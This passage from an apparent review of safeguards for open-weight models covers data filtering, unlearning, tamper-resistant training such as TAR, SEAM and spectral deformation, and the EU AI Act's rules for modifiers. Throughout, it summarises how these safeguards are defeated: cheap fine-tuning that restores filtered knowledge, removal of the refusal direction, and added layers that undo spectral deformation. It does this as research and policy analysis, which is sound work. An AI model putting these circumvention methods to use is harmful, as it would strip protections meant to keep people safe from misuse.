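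In an August 2025 study, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering before anyone changed the models' weights. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models knew no more about biothreats than before. The articles had nothing to do with biology, so they are very unlikely to have taught the models facts about biothreats. Those facts must already have been in the weights, and circuit breaking had only made them hard to reach. A company could therefore accidentally undo such a safeguard by fine-tuning a model on its own documents.

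Other unlearning methods have proved similarly easy to undo. In the studies that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer were consistently enough. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports more recent tests, which used harmless factual recall and code execution as stand-ins for dangerous abilities. The researchers wanted a method that developers could apply after an evaluation had flagged a danger, that would survive hostile fine-tuning and the removal of refusals, and that would leave useful related skills intact. No method they tried met all the requirements.

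Developers have to filter training data before pretraining, and they may learn that the filter failed only at the end of a long and expensive run. They then have no dependable way to remove the dangerous ability.

A newer approach tries to avoid this dilemma by steering dangerous knowledge into a small, known set of weights during training. The developer can then delete those weights before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) points out that this has an advantage over filtering, because a single training run produces two models, one with the ability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

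### How much 10,000 steps cost

O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 10,000 steps, so that figure is the limit of their test, not a measured breaking point. Maiwald and colleagues read it less favourably, as the most training someone would need to recover the lost performance. They estimate that a run of this length costs $50. The four hostile fine-tuning runs together took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly 8.5 processor-hours each, which they round up to 10 hours at $5 an hour.

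Whichever reading is right, computing costs would not stop many people. Someone who needed twice as many steps would pay about $100. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion on which the models originally trained.

Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples, about a page of text, to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A model trained on filtered data needs a small library of text instead, as one would expect when it has to learn a subject. Modern processors can train on that much text quickly, so obtaining the right text is the greater difficulty.

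The $50 figure applies only if a suitable collection of text is already available. Maiwald and colleagues note that it may not be, and that some people lack the skill to fine-tune a language model at all. The figure is also for a small model. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many weights and cost far more to retrain.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that has not learned a fact can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The questions were hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when the prompt included the abstract.

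Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how a model processes dangerous text, whatever its source. Models with both safeguards often failed to answer even when given the abstract. But no combination of safeguards stopped someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find the right paper for the model can also read it without its help. This is reassuring for a single fact in an abstract, but less so if the model can search hundreds of papers, combine what they contain and explain it to someone who could not have understood the originals.

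OpenAI's test of gpt-oss points to the second possibility. Although the model's pretraining data was filtered, a fine-tuned version with a web browser scored above experts on long written answers about biological threats. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case in which filtering was ineffective, and suggest that the details of the filter matter. The browser may also be part of the explanation. Developers publish too little about how, and how much, they filter for outsiders to tell whether a filter was weak or whether web search supplied what it had removed.

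### Viruses left out of biological models

Specialised biological models have the same structure as language models but learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Their developers usually release the weights, and their most common safeguard is filtering the training data. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

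In 2025 Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing viral genomes. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this improved some of the model's dual-use abilities, meaning those with both medical and harmful applications. But no version of Evo 2 was trained on the viruses from the start, so nobody can say how much ability the filter had prevented or how much of it fine-tuning restored.

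Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison for proteins. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Some of their training data filters removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The broadest removed all viral proteins and closely related proteins from other organisms, from which a model might learn much the same thing.

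In one of their tests, a model predicts how mutations affect a protein. The score is the rank correlation between its predictions and existing laboratory measurements, which is 1 if both put the mutations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.068 in the model with 650 million weights and by 0.124 in the largest model. In smaller models the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Scores on other proteins hardly changed.

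The effect of removing viral data grows with model size because larger models would otherwise score higher on viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with viral data and by 0.071 without it. A filtered model thus got 36% of the improvement that size normally brings on viral proteins, and 99% of it on other proteins. This is encouraging for developers of large models, since the filter barely reduced the abilities they wanted to keep.

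The losses varied widely around the average. In the largest model, the loss was statistically clear only for retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models had predicted best. Predictions for some other families barely changed. A filter can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, so it has little effect on families that the model would have predicted poorly anyway.

Retraining on the removed proteins undid nearly all of this. The table shows the computing needed to match the unfiltered model, in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of arithmetic operations), and its cost at the $4 per processor-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

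| Ability restored | Model size | Computing | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting hidden parts of viral proteins | 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| Predicting hidden parts of viral proteins | 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | 650 million | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs | $2–4 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | 3 billion | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs | $16–24 |

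Pretraining the largest model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, so recovery needed less than half a percent of the original computing. In the 650-million-weight model, retraining removed a gap of 0.52 to 0.63 bits per amino acid on viral proteins and raised the error on other proteins by only 0.02 to 0.04 bits.

These scores measure only prediction. None of the tests required a model to design a virus, and Maiwald and colleagues made nothing in a laboratory. On prediction, the filter worked, and it worked better in larger models, but anyone with the missing sequences could reverse its effect for the price of a restaurant meal. Those sequences came from the same public database as the rest of the training data.

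### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. During this training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software, which the company had not set out to teach it. Moonshot attributed this to security material in the general training data and to some of the reinforcement learning tasks, which concerned security (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

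Moonshot removed both from the version it released but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

The company measured the result with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program's source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses. The scores in the second column of the table come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

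| Model | Tasks solved | If the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% | 19 |

The third column is inferred from the percentages. All four are whole multiples of 1/21, which would be unlikely unless the test had 21 tasks or a multiple of that number. If it has 21, removing the security material lowered the model's score by two tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rise from seven tasks to 17 is too large to be easily explained by chance.

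By these figures, further training raised the score by 57.2 percentage points with the security material and by 47.7 without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement came from something other than the material Moonshot removed.

General programming skill probably explains much of this result. Finding a flaw in a program requires reading the code closely, working out how it handles input the programmer did not expect, and trying again after a failure. A model learns all of this by fixing ordinary bugs. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, which reduced the need for specialist knowledge, much as the abstracts did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

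The comparison can't settle the matter because Kimi K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, which carried whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Training on ordinary programming may have brought out that knowledge instead of replacing it. The filter may also have missed some security material. Separating these explanations would require pretraining a model from scratch without security material, which nobody appears to have done at a similar size. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit an ability as closely tied to useful ones as hacking is to defending software.

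*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar attempt, in which the developer kept exploit collections, malware source code and accounts of attackers' methods out of the training data. The report rates the model's ability to attack systems on its own as "competent but clearly bounded". That rating covers only the finished model, so it does not show how much filtering the data contributed. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison that measures this, even if the test is small.

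Judged by its stated aim, Moonshot did somewhat better than the small drop in score suggests. K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's open-weight model if nothing had been removed from its training data, but as released it scored lower. This comparison is the one that matters for marginal risk. However, the margin may be a single task, and the test is Moonshot's own.

No independent group appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The closest is a British and American government assessment of its predecessor, K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 2026). According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a different test from Moonshot's, while the older open model GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the part of the Chrome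 browser that runs web pages' code, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing. The most capable models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks. Repeating this assessment on K3.1 Pro would show how much of the jump from 33% to 81% holds outside Moonshot's own test.

No one has reported fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on the material that Moonshot removed. The model lost so little from the removal that an attacker has little to restore.

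### Where missing data protects

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering gives more durable protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It is less effective against simple tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, because a model can learn these from a few examples. It is also less effective for narrow scientific topics, because a model may be able to work out the missing material from what it learned about related topics. For this reason, Maiwald and colleagues' broadest filter removed proteins related to viral proteins as well as the viral proteins themselves.

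Developers can't remove everything that contributes to hacking without also removing programming, which would make the model much less useful. Knowledge of particular pathogens is easier to remove, because a model can write, reason and program well without it.

Leaving dangerous material out of training protects against misuse only as long as the material is hard to supply. Users can download data on viral proteins. If they want facts from published papers and know what to look for, searching online may work as well as retraining the model.

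Leaving dangerous material out of training is most promising for knowledge that few people have written down, such as the unpublished laboratory procedures that OpenAI used to test gpt-oss. To teach a model that knowledge, someone would first have to collect it from the people who have it. O'Brien and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues already had the missing material when they began retraining, so their figures of $50 and $80 cover only computing. Neither group measured how much time, money or expertise an outsider would need to assemble the data.

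## Weights designed to resist retraining

Data filtering forces an attacker to supply the knowledge a model lacks. Some researchers instead leave the knowledge in, or remove it after training, and then adjust the weights so that further training toward a forbidden task works poorly. The model should still work as well as before for everyone else. Researchers measure success by tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights.

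Several methods for making weights resist retraining did well in their inventors' own tests. Researchers have mostly defeated them in later tests, often in fewer than 200 training steps and sometimes without any training.

### Raising the cost of a forbidden task

The aim goes back to Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They did not expect to make harmful reuse impossible. They wanted to raise its cost in computing, data and talent until an adversary would do better to start from scratch. For data, they measure the help an adversary gets from a released model as

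advantage = best score from the released model − best score from random weights.

The adversary has the same small set of examples in both cases and may try many training settings. A second measure compares the computing needed to reach a given score. A perfect self-destructing model would give no advantage on the forbidden task and a large advantage on permitted tasks.

Henderson and colleagues tested this with a very small version of BERT and a set of professional biographies. The permitted task was to name the person's profession, and the forbidden task was to identify their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a random network learned the forbidden task from ten examples. Their method repeatedly simulates a few steps of fine-tuning on the forbidden task, then changes the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would end with a larger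 error.

A model trained against simulated fine-tuning could still name professions, but an adversary who tried 50 settings to retrain it to identify gender did about as well as when starting from random weights. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough for the model to resist up to 1,000 steps of real fine-tuning. An older method, which removes information about gender without simulating fine-tuning, had no effect once the adversary trained the model. The demonstration was small and covered one forbidden task, which the developer knew in advance and had data for.

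A year earlier, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, had pursued a related goal for commercial reasons. They wanted a company to be able to supply a classifier that works only on an authorised kind of data. Training minimises

L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis),

where L_S is the error on authorised data, L_A is the error on other data, and L_dis measures how differently the network represents the two. The constant α scales the second term, and β caps it so that the pursuit of errors does not swamp everything else. Without L_dis, training might spoil only the network's last layers, which someone could repair with a few labelled examples.

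A network trained to read digits on varied backgrounds also read plain handwritten digits with 97.0% accuracy. Non-transferable learning cut that to 11.7%, close to guessing, while accuracy on the authorised digits, those with varied backgrounds, fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%. But a low score before retraining does not show that the restriction will survive it. According to *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025), researchers had not properly evaluated how well such networks resist later training.

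### How TAR simulates an attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, brought the idea to large language models. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. It then adjusts the weights θ to minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

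In the first term, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them, for 64 steps in these experiments. L_TR measures how poorly the safeguard works after that fine-tuning, and E averages this over different simulated attacks. The second term, L_retain, preserves ordinary performance. It is the model's prediction error on harmless text plus the squared distance between its internal activity on that text and the activity before TAR began. The two λs weight the terms, and were 4 and 1 for biology.

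An inner loop carries out the simulated attack, and an outer loop makes one small change to the original weights in response. In the dangerous-knowledge experiments, the outer loop ran 750 times. Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the result of 64 training steps would take a lot of computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as if it added a fixed amount to each weight. They then work out the correction that would help the attacked model and apply it to the original one.

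The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An obvious choice is to make the attacker's error as large as possible. The model then learned to produce huge errors during the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded uncertainty. For dangerous knowledge they used

L_TR = Σ p(w) · log p(w),

summed over every possible next token w. This is lowest when the attacked model considers all tokens equally likely. With this choice, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout the attack.

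TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. Dangerous knowledge was measured with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge close to what someone would need to build a weapon or attack a computer system. Random guessing gives a score of 25%.

| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, no defence | TAR, after attacks | Best rival, after attacks | Other knowledge, no defence | Other knowledge, TAR |
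|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR's protection was much stronger than any rival method's, but it lowered scores on unrelated exam questions by an average of 10.6 points. TAR did less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied when the attacker trained an adapter or used a learning rate unlike those in the simulated attacks.

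### Small changes to the test

Qi, Wei and colleagues examined that weakness in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024). They found that protections of this kind could look strong in one test but fail when the test was changed slightly. Casper and colleagues cite the study as evidence that results depend on the attacker's training settings, and that defences which survive repeated fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

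In Casper and colleagues' comparison, inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best result in outsiders' tests is resistance to several hundred training steps. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one step usually processes several examples. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps would cover 9,600 examples.

The learning rate alone can determine the result. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retested ten earlier defences by training models until they scored 60% on the biology part of WMDP or reached 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps for some of these defences at four learning rates.

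| Model | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered training data | – | – | Not reached | 126 |

RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text resembles random noise. TAR seems to resist retraining almost completely at the lowest learning rate, with a score of only 31% after 510 steps, but it fails after 126 steps at five times that rate.

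The last row shows one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, which had resisted 10,000 steps of retraining in its developers' test. The two results are hard to compare. The filtered model ended at 62%, well above the roughly 50% its unfiltered counterpart had scored, so Rosati and colleagues' training data may have been much closer to the test questions.

### TamperBench

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common test meant to make such results comparable. They applied nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. A result counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of exam questions.

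They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so size gave no protection.

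The limit on lost quality matters because an attack can make a model comply with harmful requests but damage its abilities so badly that it may be little use to a criminal. Without the limit, the most harmful result for Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning came from a model whose MMLU-Pro score had dropped from 59% to 18%.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, the clearest benefit among the published defences. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Of that loss, 0.08 came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers.

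Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Four left the average harm from malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but the average harm after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

Defences worked better against a weaker attack, which was limited to 64 training steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. With settings tuned by Hossain and colleagues, a defence called Booster lowered the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. The weaker attack is closer than the full one to what happens when a company accidentally includes some bad examples in its own data.

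TamperBench covers only defences meant to preserve refusals, whereas TAR's best results were on dangerous knowledge. Rosati and colleagues retested TAR on dangerous knowledge, and it failed there too.

### Attacks that need no training

Defences against fine-tuning may not stop attacks that don't use fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, against attacks that exploit two known weaknesses of chat models. Refusal in these models depends heavily on a single internal direction and on the first few words of the answer.

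SEAM comes closest to producing a model that destroys itself when trained to give harmful answers. It arranges the weights so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary text point in directions as close to opposite as possible. Training that makes the model better at harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else. But suppressing refusals without training doesn't trigger this mechanism, and the harmful knowledge is still in the weights.

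The table gives, for two sets of harmful requests, the percentage that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after Kuo and colleagues removed the refusal direction.

| Defence | BeaverTails, before | After | AdvBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original safety tuning | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% |

Supplying the opening words of the answer had much less effect on models of this size, raising success by 4 to 9 points.

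The figures after the attack favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of it and counted a request as successful if any version worked. A single version chosen in advance succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, hardly more than with no attack. In a separate comparison of five defences, however, the same kind of attack succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests. SEAM clearly fails, but the results for TAR depend on the set-up.

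TAR's model was also much weaker to begin with, scoring 47.4% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 68.0% for the original model and 63.0% for SEAM's.

Kuo and colleagues propose that a defence which simulates attacks should also simulate the removal of refusals. Used alone, this lowered that attack's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it limited the success rate to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for the removal of refusals. Used alone on a smaller model, it raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

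### Making the weights hard to train

TAR and SEAM use examples of harmful text to train models to resist retraining. Spectral deformation, a method from Rosati and colleagues, needs no such examples because it rewrites the weights directly, so that the model gives the same answers but ordinary training breaks it.

Suppose part of a model computes c · w · x, with c equal to 1. The developer multiplies w by 10,000 and sets c to 1/10,000, which leaves the output unchanged. A training step that raises c by 0.001 then adds ten times the original output. To avoid such jumps, an attacker retraining the model has to use a far smaller learning rate, but then w hardly changes.

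In a real network, w is a matrix. Its singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Spectral deformation multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a chosen factor and adds a new layer after each of those layers to cancel the effect. For ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, this takes less than 15 seconds. Even with a factor of a billion, scores on ordinary tests changed by no more than a point.

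With a factor of 10,000, attempts to retrain Llama-3.1-8B on dangerous biology ruined the model at all five learning rates tested, usually within about ten steps. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success, since a ruined model is no use to the attacker. Three more advanced training algorithms, which account for how steeply the error curves, also failed once the factor was high enough. But too small a factor can make training faster.

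Spectral deformation blocks all training, which is a drawback for open-weight models. A hospital that wants to adapt the model to its own records faces the same obstacle as an attacker. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later methods might block training on only some kinds of data.

### What the limits on slowing training prove

The theory begins with a standard result. If the error is a convex function of the weights, the best general method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within ε of the minimum after

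√(2L · d² / ε) − 1

steps. Here d is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and L limits how sharply the error can curve. Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies this number by about 100. But the formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, so a larger L does not prove that a particular attempt will be slow. Rosati and colleagues' experiments have to supply that part of the case.

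They then prove a lower bound on the curvature. It applies where part of the table of second derivatives of the error is a product A · B · C, with B one of the network's weight matrices. The largest curvature is then at least

σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂,

where σ₁(B) is B's largest singular value, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two matrices, and the angles measure how well the three line up. Raising σ₁(B) therefore raises the curvature, unless the matrices are so badly aligned that a cosine is close to zero.

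Two further theorems set the limits of this approach. The first shows that any change that leaves a network's outputs the same but raises its curvature without bound must act through the weight matrices, assuming a feed-forward network with inputs of limited size and smooth components that do not greatly amplify their input. The second shows that an attacker can counter such a change by adding layers. If a network has n weight matrices and their largest singular value is M, the attacker can reduce M to its k-th root by adding at most (k − 1) · n layers. With 32 matrices and M at a million, 64 extra layers are enough to reduce M to 100. Rosati and colleagues extend these results to other common designs under further technical assumptions.

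The defender can raise the factor enormously while the attacker's model grows only in proportion to k. In a test on a language model with 360 million weights, undoing a factor of 100,000 took a model about four times as large, and undoing a factor of ten million took one about ten times as large. The larger attack needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a home graphics card. A tenfold increase would take a model with 70 billion weights to 700 billion, which few individuals could train. However, Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who recognises the added layers may have an easier way to undo the change.

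Rosati and colleagues also say that the attack works against any defence that maximises training time. The theorems do not establish this on their own. A developer might also slow training by trapping it in a poor solution or by starting it far from a good one, and they reject both routes based on earlier research. The theorems also do not cover a defence that removes the knowledge itself.

For real security, they suggest looking at hardware that runs only approved models, or at forms of encryption. Casper and colleagues report that current systems for computing on encrypted data can handle models with only tens of millions of weights. Users also could not run such a model independently, so it would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

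### When a higher cost is worth having

Defenders of this research reply that a barrier can be useful without being permanent. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. Rosati and colleagues consider their method useful against accidents and against people with little skill or computing power, but not against states. Tamirisa and colleagues add that developers are expected under American law to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a developer who releases a model that anyone can easily make harmful may be liable.

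This reply is convincing for accidents, because every company that fine-tunes a protected model benefits from the protection. It is less convincing for deliberate misuse. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Only one person has to do the retraining, because others can download the result, as they already do with chat models modified not to refuse requests.

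A fair test could measure whether a defence makes retraining difficult enough. It would let the attacker choose the best settings and count all the computing used, including failed attempts. It would also record how much data the attack needs and whether a suitable collection is already available. In Rosati and colleagues' retest, an attacker using the best settings needed 66 steps against TAR and 10 against an unprotected model, so TAR made the successful run 6.6 times as long.

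Attacks and defences should both be judged partly by how much they reduce the model's quality. An attack that ruins the model has failed, but a defence also has a serious drawback for honest users if it lowers the model's scores on general exam questions by more than 20 points, as TAR did in tests by Hossain and colleagues and by Kuo and colleagues. Henderson and colleagues compared the protected model with starting from random weights, which is too lenient a standard for today's large models because hardly anyone could train one from scratch. They recognised that an attacker can switch to an equally capable model without the protection. It is therefore more useful to compare the protected model with the best unprotected model that anyone can download.

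Of the resources needed to retrain a protected model, skill is the hardest to measure. Henderson and colleagues wanted retraining to require more talent, but their two formulas cover only data and computing. The later tests measured steps, settings and scores, but not skill, and experts carried out every attack. Researchers could measure skill directly by giving people with different amounts of experience the same protected model and budget, and recording how many succeed.

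## Rules for releasing and modifying model weights

No known training method reliably stops someone from retraining a model they have downloaded, so governments and developers also rely on laws and licences. One company may train a model, another may adapt it for customers, a hobbyist may remove its refusals and upload the result, and a criminal may download that version. Laws have to specify who is responsible for the model at each stage, and a European Union rule in force does this in part.

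### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies an existing model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

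As an indicative test, the Commission counts the arithmetic operations used in training. The modifier becomes a provider if

operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original.

If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold for a modifier to become a provider is a third of that, or 10²⁵. If the model has 70 billion weights and someone fine-tunes it on a million tokens, the usual rule of six operations per weight per token gives 6 × 70 billion × 1 million, or 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The threshold is about 24 million times higher, so that person would not become a provider. Since the number of weights is the same in both calculations, the result depends only on the amount of text. By the same rule, the original training used about 71 trillion tokens, so the modifier would need about 24 trillion to reach the threshold.

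Some developers do not disclose how much computing they used, and a modifier who cannot find out or estimate the figure uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the 10²⁵ above which the Act presumes such risk. For other models, it is about 3.3 × 10²², a third of the 10²³ at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.

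The Commission made the test relative so that it would treat large and small models alike. Training on a given amount of new text takes ten times as many operations if the model has ten times as many weights, so under a fixed limit, those who modify large models would become providers after training on much less new text. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

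Anyone who becomes a provider must in most cases keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For a modifier, these duties cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then also notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

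The rule still appears to be current. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third threshold and says that most fine-tuning falls below it. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments published in July 2026, lists none that affects modifiers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict access to models and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission has mostly preferred technical discussions with companies so far and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

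### Why removing safeguards stays below the line

The one-third threshold measures how much training someone did. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Even teaching a model a subject that its developer had filtered out can stay far below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 1/1,800 of the original amount of text, a proportion that would have to rise 600-fold to reach a third. Those models are, however, too small to count as general-purpose by the Commission's usual test.

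OpenAI imagined an adversary for gpt-oss with a computing budget of at least $1 million. That adversary might also stay below the one-third threshold, since training the larger model cost an estimated $4.2 million, a third of which is $1.4 million.

Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need too little computing to trigger the rule. The criticism is right about modifiers but less so about original developers. The Commission shifts duties to the modifier partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification large enough to trigger the rule will change the systemic risk. By implication, the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and anyone who publishes weights in 2026 knows that somebody will remove the model's refusals. If the Commission enforces the Act on this reading, the developer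 of a model with systemic risk has to take versions without refusals into account before release. Developers of smaller models, which include many of the models people can run at home, have no duty to assess systemic risks.

Lowering the threshold would do little to close the gap. An ordinary provider has no duty to make a model refuse anything, and a provider who releases a model without systemic risk under a free and open-source licence is exempt from most of the documentation. A hobbyist who uploads a model stripped of its safeguards might not count as a provider at all, since the Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if they are free. A lower threshold would, however, create new paperwork for a company that fine-tuned a model for its help desk.

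The Commission's underlying test, whether a modification significantly changes the model's systemic risk, might be a better route. Removing a highly capable model's refusals could do so, however little computing it takes. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, reads the guidelines as requiring a case-by-case judgment, with the one-third figure as a presumption. The Commission's FAQ is less flexible, saying modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the Act means.

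A separate part of the Act covers AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models, and its rules depend on the purpose of a modification rather than its size. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone who changes a system or its area of use may become its provider if the result is high-risk. A firm that turned a general writing assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants could therefore become responsible for it without training anything. This comes closer to regulating the new task itself, but the July 2026 amendments postponed the duties for such uses to December 2027. The test also does little to stop someone who is already willing to break the law.

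*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) says lawmakers could require modifiers to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents, or require the original developers to install safeguards and limit some modifications. The first option suits companies that regulators can identify and locate. The second applies to a few firms that regulators can find, but those firms do not yet have a reliable way to limit modification after publishing the weights. A strict version of the second option would therefore require them, in practice, to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model or keep the weights private.

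### Three proposals in the United States

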